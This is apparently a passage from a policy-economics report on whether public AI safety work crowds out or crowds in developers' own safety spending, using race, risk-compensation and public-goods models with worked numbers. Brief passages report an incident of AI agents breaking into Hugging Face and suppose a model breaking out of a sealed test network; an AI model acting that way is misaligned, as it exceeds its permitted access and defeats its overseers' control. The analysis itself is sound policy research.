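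AI developers might resemble the airlines if they share a software supplier through which hackers could reach all of them, or if a scandal at one company would bring strict rules for the whole industry. But much of the harm a developer might have to pay for comes from its own model, and safety work on that model is useful whatever its rivals do. All frontier developers also already do some safety work, so they are unlikely to be in the position of two airlines with no screening.

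### Projects with a minimum cost

Some projects, such as a bridge or a secure site for testing dangerous models, are useless until they are complete. Kessing (2007), in *Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, found that when people contribute to such a project over time, one person's contributions encourage the others to contribute. If the good is useful at any size, one person's contributions discourage the others from contributing.

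Suppose a test site costs 60 and would be worth 25 to each of three developers. None would build it alone. Each will pay 20 if it expects the other two to do the same, but nothing if it expects them to pay nothing. If the state commits 40, a single developer can gain by paying the remaining 20. Private spending then rises from 0 to 20 if nobody would have paid without the state. If the developers would have shared the full cost, private spending falls from 60 to 20, and the crowding-out rate is 1.

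Andreoni (1998) uses the same logic in his theory of fundraising to explain why charities announce a large first gift, known as seed money, before asking the public for donations. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested the idea by writing to 3,000 households on behalf of a university. Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal increased contributions almost sixfold. The result fits Andreoni's theory, but donors may also have taken the larger gift as a sign that the project was good.

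Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009), in *Seeds to Succeed*, separated these explanations in a laboratory by changing the minimum cost of a shared project. Pairs of students decided how much to contribute, and in some sessions the second student saw the first one's contribution before deciding. When the minimum cost was high, students without this information often failed to fund the project, and revealing the first contribution solved the problem. When the minimum was low, those without it gave extra to make sure the project succeeded. Revealing the first contribution removed that worry, so students gave less.

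Seed money is most likely to increase private spending on projects that would otherwise fail. A large frontier developer can afford most safety projects alone, and there are few enough such companies to negotiate a shared contract. A developer might also prefer a private test site to one that its rivals can use. An incident database is a better candidate for seed money, because several companies must contribute reports before any of them can learn much from it.

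### Public tests and private repairs

A public test can also increase private spending by identifying which weaknesses a developer needs to repair. Suppose a model has 100 possible weaknesses, of which 12 are real. Each repair costs the developer 4, and each real weakness would cost it 20 if left unrepaired. If the developer doesn't know which weaknesses are real, each repair has an expected benefit of 2.4 (12% of 20), so the developer repairs nothing. Once a test identifies a real weakness, repairing it is worth 20, so the developer makes the repair. The test therefore meets the condition for crowding in, because it raises the benefit of private repair work.

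A developer that would bear only 3 of the harm from each fault would still not pay 4 to repair it. Public tests for rare disasters may therefore lead to few repairs, unless a regulator requires them or publicity increases the developer's losses from the fault. Some faults may have no known remedy, and a developer may train its model to pass the public test without removing the underlying weakness. It could also refuse to give testers access so that it doesn't have to deal with what they find.

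A developer that has reason to repair faults may spend less on testing and more on repairs. Suppose it used to spend 10 on its own tests, which found 5 of the 12 faults. The state then spends 15 on a testing team, and the developer stops testing.

| | Developer tests | State finds the same 5 faults | State finds all 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending on tests | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's spending on repairs | 20 | 20 | 48 |
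| Developer's total spending | 30 | 20 | 48 |
| Overall crowding-out rate | – | 0.67 | −1.2 |

If the public team only repeats the developer's work, the developer saves 10 and the model is no safer. If the team also finds the other 7 faults, the developer spends 28 more on repairs and its total safety spending rises by 60%. With these numbers, total private spending rises only if the public team finds at least 3 faults that the developer would have missed. An official who looked only at the testing budget would see it fall from 10 to 0 in both cases.

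## Can cheaper safety leave the risk unchanged because developers move faster?

A developer that keeps its whole safety budget can still cancel the benefit of public safety work. If free tools make its next model less dangerous, it may release the model sooner or build a more capable one. This response is called risk compensation, and *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay built around a simple economic model, treats it separately from crowding out. The two can easily occur together, because a developer can use money it no longer needs for safety to speed up development.

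### Faster driving in safer cars

The best-known example is driving, where Peltzman (1975) concluded that drivers had largely offset the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no compensation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition, gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples of the usual pattern, in which extra risk-taking reduces the safety benefit but does not eliminate it.

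The essay gives two reasons not to dismiss the effect. First, drivers would surely take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. Second, drivers may take a long time to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study done soon after a new safety rule could miss any change in how they drive.

The evidence for a large effect is apparently strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. According to the essay, this is because an ordinary driver gains little by speeding, whereas a racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win. If so, AI developers trying to beat each other should compensate more than commuters do.

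### How far would one developer go?

Risk compensation can occur even without a rival developer. In the essay's main model, outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and a single developer then chooses a level of capabilities *C*. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer gets 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where *k* is the value it places on life without AI.

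One more unit of capabilities raises the developer's reward by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops adding capabilities where the two are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at zero if *S* is less than *k*. If *k* is 0, *C* equals *S*, so the risk of catastrophe stays at 63% however much safety work outsiders do. If *k* is positive, more safety work raises the risk. The table shows results for *k* = 1, first with no limit on capabilities and then with a limit of 1.

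| Outside safety work | Capabilities, no limit | Risk | Capabilities, limit of 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 1 | 10% |

In the first row, the technology is so dangerous that the developer does not use it. The essay compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once people were flying, further safety work made each flight much safer, because flying more recklessly would have gained passengers very little. The limit of 1 in the table has the same effect.

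Compensation can therefore be large only if safety concerns are holding developers back a lot. A reader who commented on the essay doubted that they were, and its author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought this could well change. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. If developers start to hold back, they will have more room to respond to safer technology by speeding up.

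### A race between two developers

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. In a simple model, two developers each have 100 units to divide between performance and safety. The first puts *x* into performance and the second puts in *y*, so the first wins with probability x/(x + y). If the first wins, its product is safe with probability θ(100 − x)/(x + θ(100 − x)), where θ measures how much each unit of safety spending achieves. A developer receives the prize only if it wins and its product is safe, so its expected reward, as a share of the prize, is these two probabilities multiplied together.

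To find the best *x*, set the proportional gain in the chance of winning equal to the proportional loss in the chance of being safe. When both developers choose the same *x*, this gives

(100 − x)(x + θ(100 − x)) = 200x

At θ = 1, the left side is 100(100 − *x*), so *x* is 33.3 and the risk of disaster is 33.3%. If a public tool doubles θ, the equation becomes *x*² − 500*x* + 20,000 = 0, and the solution below 100 is 43.8.

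| | Before the tool | With the tool, same behaviour | With the tool, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance spending, each | 33.3 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Safety spending, each | 66.7 | 66.7 | 56.2 |
| Safety effort (θ × spending) | 66.7 | 133.3 | 112.3 |
| Risk of disaster | 33.3% | 20% | 28.1% |

Each developer spends 16% less on safety, yet its safety effort rises by 68%. The risk falls by about 5 percentage points, compared with 13 if nobody had changed their behaviour, so the race offsets about three fifths of the tool's benefit.

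The developers speed up because the tool reduces how much safety they lose by doing so. When both spend 33.3 on performance, one more unit of performance raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.5% of its value. Before the tool, it also lowered the chance of being safe by 1.5%, so there was nothing to gain. With the tool, it lowers that chance by only 0.9%. If just one developer reacted, it would raise its performance spending to 41.4, and its expected reward would rise from 0.40 of the prize to 0.41. But its rival has the same incentive, so both end up spending 43.8, neither is ahead, and each expects 0.36. Both would be better off if they agreed to stay at 33.3.

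In this example compensation is never complete, because the equilibrium risk equals (100 − *x*)/200, which falls as *x* rises. But large increases in the productivity of safety spending reduce the risk surprisingly little. To halve the original risk, the tool would have to make safety spending ten times as productive, and developers would by then have halved their safety budgets. If they didn't change their behaviour, making it 2.5 times as productive would be enough.

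More cautious developers start from a lower risk but offset a larger share of the tool's benefit. Suppose a disaster would harm each developer by as much as the prize is worth, whichever developer it started with. Each then puts only 20 into performance, and the risk is 20%. Doubling θ would cut the risk to 11% if behaviour stayed the same, but the risk at the new equilibrium is 17.5%. The change in behaviour offsets about 72% of the benefit, compared with 61% in the original race.

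### Limits on performance

The example resembles a model that Robert Trager and four colleagues described in a 2022 working paper. The model starts with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could keep the same performance and be safer, or move along the new curve to a more capable and riskier system. Modeling Cooperation explains that competition can lead companies so far along the curve that the systems they deploy are as risky as before the breakthrough.

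The benefit of cheaper safety remains when companies are already at what the model calls a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. In the race above, if a chip shortage kept each developer's performance spending at or below 40, the tool would lower the risk to 25% instead of 28%. Small safety improvements can therefore do more good among reckless companies, which are already at the boundary, than among careful ones. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough may also help researchers push the boundary out, in which case companies would again offset some of the benefit by pursuing more performance.

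In this model, a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and the race uses a particular rule to decide the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this case highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, finds that increases in risk are less unusual. In its model, a state chooses whether to wait, use a cautious version of a technology or use a more capable and dangerous one. Suppose the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the dangerous one has a 40% chance, and a state will accept at most 30%. Safety research that cuts both risks by a quarter makes the dangerous version just acceptable, so the state switches to it and the actual risk jumps from under 5% to 30%. Once states are using the most dangerous version, they have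 nothing riskier to switch to, so further research can only reduce the risk.

Stafford and colleagues find that this turning point comes earlier when the rivals are more hostile. Very hostile rivals are willing to use the dangerous version even when it is very unsafe, so research has less effect on which version they choose. Hostility still makes disaster more likely overall.

### Free computing time and additional rivals

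Some public programmes give developers general resources, such as computing time, that they can use for either safety or speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing resources and divide them between safety and performance. Performance grows with the computing used for it, raised to the power α₁. The odds of avoiding disaster grow with the computing used for safety, raised to the power α₂, and fall with performance, raised to the power *t*. A high *t* means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

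If developers buy twice as much computing for both purposes, the odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α₂ − tα₁). In the race above, all three parameters equal 1, so the odds don't change. Giving each developer 200 instead of 100 would double its safety spending to 133.3 and leave the risk at 33.3%. If *t* were 2, the same doubling would halve the odds of safety, from 2:1 to 1:1, unless developers shifted their spending towards safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical developers, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely exactly when *t* is greater than α₂/α₁.

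They found this result by solving the model numerically for many sets of parameters and did not prove that it always holds. They also point out that much less research exists on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. A government would therefore find it hard to know in advance whether free computing would help. Helping only one developer can have different effects, and in their model a very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely because rivals can no longer compete.

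*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, here in a race to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

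Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a company might join such a race because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out. She also says that extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few competitors, and suggests limiting their number before offering support. The paper finds that a cautious public entrant can also help, and UChicago Harris reports that such a government project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. The state would then crowd in private safety efforts by competing in the race instead of supplying tools.

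Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and increases the risk. Risk also rises when the two-developer race is extended to four developers, from 33% to 43% before the tool is introduced. Doubling θ then lowers it only to 36%, which is still higher than with two developers and no tool.

This result does not hold in every model. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitively Irresponsible*, danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads make a bigger difference to the chance of winning. If the chance of winning in the two-developer race depended on the square of performance, the risk would be 50%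 before the tool and 41% after it.

All of these models assume that developers trade safety against speed in a consistent way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this describes some decisions well and others poorly, because the political feasibility of a safety measure depends on more than how much usefulness the company gives up. A developer may refuse a measure that sacrifices little usefulness, or keep one that sacrifices a lot, for reasons that have little to do with the race.

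### Can faster safety research slow a race down?

Safety progress from outside the companies can also make developers more patient. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety, meaning the state of research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capabilities at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

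The companies can "race", developing at full speed forever, or "pace", letting capabilities advance only as fast as safety. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is a constant *h* whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh consider equilibria in which each company responds only to the current levels of capabilities and safety. Permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium if *h* is below (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing can't be one if *h* is above (1 − g)α. Between those two values, either can be an equilibrium.

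With α = 2, β = 1 and h = 0.3, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at 0.5, so the companies race. If safety advances at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever no longer is. Faster safety research leads the companies to stay within what is safe because they now give up only a tenth of their maximum speed by doing so. This is the reverse of the two-developer race, where public help made speed more attractive.

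The benefit is less certain if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety. When safety advances at almost full speed, this gap grows very slowly even if companies race, so they have less reason to fear racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that some racing equilibria survive however close *g* gets to 1. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, their formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium whenever each unit of the gap adds less than 4 to the risk per unit of time.

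Two companies can therefore end up in a race that neither wants. When racing and pacing are both possible equilibria, a company that slows down alone gives up its lead and gets only a short period of safety, since its rival will keep going. Public research can make pacing possible, but each company still has to expect the other to slow down too.

Secrecy makes that harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break away. A government team that tests unreleased models might reduce this temptation if it could tell rivals how far each company had got, but a free testing tool that each company uses in private would not.

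Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out companies' own safety work, so it has no crowding out. It also assumes that companies care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took the harm to society into account.

### People playing an AI race

Direct evidence on these models is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

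Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The researchers set the maximum chance at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups, which a player reached by choosing unsafe development every time. This resembles a test of risk compensation, since safer technology would make the same unsafe choice less likely to end badly. If players compensate, those facing a lower maximum should choose unsafe development more often.

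The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, did not predict unsafe choices either. Players seemed to take more risks when the maximum was only 10%, but this difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

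The rival's behaviour mattered more. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers added after their original predictions failed.

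Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that people compensate less for safer technology, and copy rivals more, than the two-developer race model implies. But an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and the public. The players also had no safety budget to cut. The results give some reason to doubt that developers would respond to a safer technology as precisely as the equations imply, but they are weak evidence of how much developers would respond.

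### If it takes a failure to make developers spend

Public safety work could also lower private investment by preventing the failures that prompt it. Outside work can replace safety work a company would have paid for anyway, but companies are willing to pay for more safety work when they, governments and the public become more worried. For example, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face gave developers stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security.

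If public work prevents incidents like that, nobody becomes more worried and the extra investment never comes. In the long run, total safety effort might end up roughly where it would have been without the public programme. In a stronger version of the argument, preventing small failures does harm. A frightening but limited accident might lead governments to agree on strict rules before AI systems can do irreversible damage. Public safety work might prevent that accident without preventing a later, larger one.

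People who accept this reasoning would steer public money away from problems that companies are about to fix. They would fund work with little effect on near-term failures, such as research on controlling far more capable systems or methods for verifying an international treaty.

How much of the benefit of public safety work disappears depends on how companies react to failures. Suppose the number of incidents a year is 120 divided by total safety effort, and developers put in 7.5 units of effort for each incident. Without public work, they put in 30 units and there are 4 incidents. If the state adds 10 units, there would be 3 incidents if developers kept putting in 30. But because there are fewer incidents, developers cut their effort to 25.4 units, which results in about 3.4 incidents. Each unit of public effort therefore displaces 0.46 units of developers' effort (the crowding-out rate),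 so public work still reduces both incidents and risk. Displacement would be complete only if developers tolerated exactly 4 incidents a year and adjusted their effort to stay at that number.

The best reply to the stronger version is that accidents are a bad way to raise safety spending. If an accident does 10 units of harm to the public and leads developers to spend 3 more units on safety, the government could have spent those 3 units itself, or required developers to, without anyone being hurt. Most of the people harmed by waiting for an accident would also have had no say in the decision to wait.

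Developers may also learn the wrong lesson from an accident, or none. A commenter on *AI and the probability of conflict*, an online essay, warns that developers in an arms race may ignore visible warning signs, or patch them and keep making their systems more powerful. A patch removes the symptom that worried people, so the next warning might come only when systems are more dangerous. At some point a failure could be too large to recover from, and even those who see accidents as useful warnings agree that prevention must then come first. Nobody knows when that point will arrive, so holding back safety work until then is risky.

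Publicly funded safety work can also produce warnings. If a government team shows that a model will break out of a sealed test network, the developer, its customers and the legislature can learn about the danger before anyone is harmed. The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back similarly argued that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such work could make developers more cautious, provided the state publishes its findings.

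## Who waits for whom when public provision is expected?

Expected public provision can change what developers spend before the state has spent anything. In the simplest case, a developer that expects help may postpone its own safety work. A leading developer may also withhold a tool that it could share, and a public agency may hold back its own money in the hope that companies will invest first.

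### A tool the state might supply next year

Suppose a testing tool costs a developer 10 and is worth 8 a year for three years. Building it now yields 24 − 10 = 14. The developer could instead wait a year to see whether the state supplies an equivalent tool free, which happens with probability *q*. If it does, the developer gets two years' use, worth 16. If it doesn't, the developer builds the tool itself and gains 16 − 10 = 6. Waiting is therefore worth 6 + 10*q* on average, which is more than the 14 from building now when *q* exceeds 0.8.

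A developer gains by waiting when the expected saving (the tool's cost multiplied by *q*) is greater than the benefit lost during the wait. Delay is therefore most likely for expensive tools that pay for themselves slowly. A tool that costs 10 and is worth 4 a year for six years also yields a net 14 if the developer builds it now, but the developer would wait at any *q* above 0.4. Software for testing this year's models probably resembles the 8-a-year tool, while a secure test site is more like the 4-a-year one.

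The developer's choice also depends on how soon the state would supply the tool. If the developer had to wait only six months for the tool worth 8 a year, it would lose 4 instead of 8, so it would wait at any *q* above 0.4. It would never wait two years, because it would lose 16 to save at most 10. It also wouldn't wait a year for a public tool worth only 6 a year to it, even if the state were certain to supply it, because two years' use would be worth 12, less than the 14 from building now.

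A developer that has waited once may wait again. With two years left, building the tool, which is worth 8 a year, yields a net 6, while waiting another year yields an expected 8*q*, so the developer waits if it believes *q* is above 0.75. If the state still supplies nothing, the developer won't build the tool, because the one remaining year of use is worth less than the tool costs. An over-optimistic developer can therefore go without the tool for all three years.

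This kind of displacement is easy to miss. In the first year the developer spends nothing instead of 10, but public spending is also zero, so there is no crowding-out rate to calculate. A later study comparing developers' budgets before and after the public tool appeared would use as its baseline a year in which they had already cut back.

Developers wait too long when some of the harm during the wait falls on other people. Suppose the tool would also prevent harm of 5 a year to outsiders. A year's wait then costs society 13 and can save at most 10, so waiting is never worthwhile for society, but the developer still waits if *q* is above 0.8. Society saves the 10 only if the state was going to build its tool anyway, for example because other developers need it. Otherwise, taxpayers simply pay for the tool instead of the developer.

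### Waiting for whoever can do it most cheaply

Developers may also wait for each other. Bliss and Nalebuff's *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (1984) studied a group in which one member has to pay for something that benefits everyone. According to Bilodeau and Slivinski's *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (1994), everyone in this model values the good equally, but each member has a different cost that only they know. In equilibrium, members with higher costs wait longer, so the one with the lowest cost pays.

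For example, suppose two developers would each gain 8 a year from a shared tool that never goes out of date. Each knows its own cost of building it, but knows only that the other's cost is between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely. If we ignore interest, a developer with a cost of 7 waits two months for the other to build it, one with a cost of 10 waits eight months, and one with a cost of 14 waits more than three years.

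Both developers follow the same rule as the developer that waited for the state. At first, each thinks the other may well have a low cost and be about to build. As time passes and neither builds, each concludes that the other's cost is probably high, so the chance of getting a free tool falls. A developer with a cost of 10 stops waiting when that chance falls to a rate of 0.8 a year.

The delay does have a benefit, because only the developer that can build the tool most cheaply builds it. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg point out that when everyone acts at once and only the largest effort counts, several people may pay for work that turns out to be useless.

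Adding another party that might pay can make it less likely that anyone does. *Let George Do It* describes the volunteer's dilemma, a game devised by Andreas Diekmann in which everyone decides at the same time whether to pay for something that needs only one volunteer. If volunteering costs half of what each person would gain, two people each have a 50% chance of volunteering, which leaves a 25% chance that neither does. With three people, each has a 29% chance of volunteering, and the chance that nobody does rises to 35%. A new public agency could have this effect if it were as reluctant to pay as the developers.

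Bilodeau and Slivinski argue that Bliss and Nalebuff's model does not determine who will volunteer. When people can wait forever, there are many equilibria, and any member of the group could be the volunteer. If everyone instead has a limited time in which to benefit and knows everyone else's costs and benefits, there is almost always a single outcome. All else equal, the person for whom the good is worth most relative to its cost volunteers immediately.

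Suppose a shared tool will be useful for three years and costs 10, whoever builds it. Developer A would gain 8 a year from it and developer B 5. After the first year, B would never build, because its remaining gain would be less than 10. Knowing this, A would build at once. Just before the first year ends, B would predict this and wait, so A would build then too. The same reasoning works backwards to the first day, when A builds the tool and B pays nothing.

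Suppose the model also includes an agency that would gain 30 a year on the public's behalf. The agency would still find the tool worth building with little more than four months of use left, long after both developers had given up. By the same logic, the agency builds the tool on the first day and neither developer pays. Real organisations are unlikely to reason through so many steps, and they don't know each other's costs exactly. But the model suggests that developers have good reason to expect the state to pay when a danger falls mainly on the public.

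### Committing early to a small contribution

A contributor can also shift the cost to others by acting first and giving little. Varian showed in 1994 that people contribute no more in total to a public good, and sometimes less, when they decide one after another than when they decide at the same time. Suppose two contributors have 100 each and give equal weight to private use and a common fund, as in the earlier tax example. If they decide at the same time, each gives 33.3 and the fund holds 66.7. If one decides first and the other sees the decision, the first gives nothing and the second gives 50. The fund is a quarter smaller, but the first contributor keeps the full 100 and is better off.

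This works only if the first contributor can't easily change its mind. A developer that announces a small safety budget can raise it the following month, so the state may not respond. Disbanding a safety team is harder to reverse.

Laboratory experiments support only part of the theory. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) reviews tests of Varian's model in which total contributions were lower when people took turns, as predicted. But the players gave nearly equal amounts, because those who went second were unwilling to give much if the first player had not. Some even gave less than was in their own interest, apparently to punish a first player who gave nothing. A government might react similarly to a developer that openly left safety to the taxpayer, but its refusal would also hurt the public.

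Contributors may also delay because they lack information. In *Time Dynamics and Incomplete Information in the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Gradstein, 1992), a limited number of contributors with incomplete information give too little and too late. In an unlimited population, the delay may disappear, but people still give too little. There are only a few frontier developers, so the case with delay is the relevant one.

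Contributors may choose to act at the same time to avoid going second. In *The Role of Endogenous Timing in Public Goods Provision* (Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton, 2025), two players choose when to act before they decide how much to give. Whoever leads can leave most of the cost to the other, so both end up deciding at the same time, and they contribute more in total than if one had led. In the two-person example above, this timing would keep the fund at 66.7 instead of 50.

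Itaya and colleagues made a similar prediction for players with fairly equal incomes, but their own experiment did not confirm it. Participants with relatively low incomes preferred to go first, as predicted, but those with relatively high incomes preferred to go second. The researchers suspect that these choices reflected participants' attitudes to the risk of not knowing when the other player would act. The amounts people gave matched the theory better than their timing did, so such models probably predict how much contributors give better than when they give it.

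### A rescuer who can't say no

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a person neglects a problem because someone else will feel obliged to help. In a common example, people who know that the young won't let them starve in old age have less reason to save for retirement. The young would prefer them to save, but can't make them do so once the money is spent.

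The state can face the same problem with developers. Suppose a safeguard would cost either of them 10 to build, and an accident without it would cost the developer 15 and the public 40. The developer would build the safeguard if it expected no help. But the state would pay 10 to avoid a public loss of 40, so the developer can leave the work to the state. The state could prevent this by threatening to let the accident happen, but only if the developer believed the threat. The dilemma disappears if the accident would cost the developer only 3, because the developer would not pay 10 for the safeguard even if it expected no help.

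Hall (2015), in *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, tested the effect of a government backstop in a laboratory. Participants could contribute to a shared good that required a minimum total, and they got their money back if the group fell short. In the baseline sessions, nobody got the good after a shortfall. In the others, the government then paid for it with a compulsory tax. Participants were less willing to contribute with this backstop. Hall argues that this effect adds to the other kinds of crowding out economists have studied.

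The earlier example of a test site that costs 60 and is worth 25 to each of three developers shows why a backstop has this effect. Each developer is supposed to pay 20. Without a backstop, a developer whose refusal stops the project loses a net benefit of 5. If the state would build the site anyway and tax each developer 20, a developer loses nothing by refusing. If general taxpayers would cover the bill, refusing saves the developer almost 20. The temptation to refuse is therefore probably stronger for real developers than for people who know they will pay the backstop tax. Seed money for the same kind of project can have the opposite effect, because the state commits it before companies decide.

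### Withholding a tool or sharing it

A developer may gain by hiding a better safety tool, or by never building it. Buchholz and Konrad made a similar argument about climate policy in 1994. Elsayyad and Morath (2013) explain in *Technology Transfers for Climate Change* that a country may choose to be "less green" to strengthen its negotiating position.

Suppose two developers would each gain 20 from a safety project that costs 30. Neither would pay for it alone, so they agree to pay 15 each and both gain 5. If one of them had a technology that cut its own cost to 18, it would be willing to do the project alone. The other developer would know this and could refuse to pay. The first developer would then gain only 2, less than the 5 it would have gained without the technology. A developer might have a similar reason to keep quiet about a cheap safeguard while it negotiates with the state over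 who should pay for a shared programme.

Elsayyad and Morath find that sharing technology can have the opposite effect, because it can stop others from delaying. In their model, two countries can contribute to climate protection now or later. If they wait, they learn how much protection is worth to them, but protection becomes more expensive. The country that turns out to value it more alone pays for any later protection, so each country has a reason to wait in case the other ends up paying.

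If the two countries are alike, each has a 50% chance of being the one that pays later. If the possible benefits are also spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the formulas imply that both countries wait unless protection will cost at least twice as much later. For example, both wait if a unit of protection costs 6 now and 10 later. If one country then shares a technology that lowers the cost to 4 now and 9 later, waiting would more than double the cost, so they pay for protection immediately. In the general model, the country that wants more early protection pays for all of it, so a country that wants less may spend less by sharing its technology.

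The countries will stop waiting only if the technology reduces the current cost by a larger proportion than the future cost. If it reduced the cost to 5 now and 7 later, both would keep waiting. For the same reason, a public tool that developers can use today may bring their safety work forward, while announcing that a much better tool will arrive next year may delay it.

Expected public provision is probably a weak reason for a developer to withhold a tool it has already built. Suppose sharing the tool would cost 2 in documentation and support, but would make products safer and save the developer 3 a year by preventing scandals that hurt the whole industry. Waiting a year for the state to publish an equivalent tool would save at most 2 and lose 3. If the developer still withholds its tool, it more likely wants to keep an advantage over its rivals or to avoid paying more in a joint programme.

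### Letting a rival launch first

Companies may also delay a launch to learn from a rival's experience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. A safe system earns money, while an unsafe one causes an accident. The company then pays part of the damage and can withdraw the system to prevent further harm. A company that launches first keeps a larger share of the market if its rival enters later.

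The two systems may share the same faults because they use similar technology. In the extreme case, either both are safe or both are unsafe, so each company can learn whether its own system is safe from the other's launch. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case. It assumes that the systems have a 25% chance of being unsafe, that a lone company with a safe system earns 1 per period, and that a company that launches first keeps 60% of the market. The two periods count equally.

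| Expected profit per company | Tests catch 70% of unsafe systems, accident costs 5 | Tests catch all unsafe systems, accident costs 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch now | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Launches now while rival waits | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Waits while rival launches now | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both wait | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| Result | Both wait | Both launch now |

In the middle column, each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because it hopes to learn from the rival's launch. Yet their combined profit would be 0.25 if at least one launched now, compared with 0.11 if both wait. In the right-hand column, each does better by launching, even though both would earn more if they waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They find that such races are more likely when the first company to launch gains a bigger advantage and when the companies' technologies are more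 alike.

The companies' reluctance to launch first may cost them profit, but unlike delayed safety work, it keeps a potentially dangerous system off the market. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is best if neither company launches early, unless later benefits count for sufficiently more than current ones.

Better public tests would give companies some of the information they might otherwise wait to get from a rival's customers. If the tests in the middle column caught every unsafe system, both companies would still wait, but each would expect to earn 0.375 instead of 0.056. In the right-hand column, the companies race even though the tests are already perfect. Choi and colleagues find that better testing can make a race more or less likely, so a government can't assume that free tests will slow companies down.

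### Can an agency promise to wait?

An agency that wants companies to invest first could promise not to supply a tool for some time. The promise works only if it lasts longer than a developer needs to recover the cost of building its own. For the tool that costs 10 and is worth 8 a year, that is 15 months. If the agency promised to supply the tool after a year, the developer would lose 8 by waiting and save 10, so it would wait. If the developer expected nothing for two years, it would build now. For the tool worth 4 a year, the promise would have to last more than two and a half years.

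The developer may build now even if it doubts that the agency will keep its promise. Suppose the agency promises to stay out for two years, but the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that it will give in after one. Waiting is then worth at most 13.6 on average, while building now is worth 14, so the developer still builds now.

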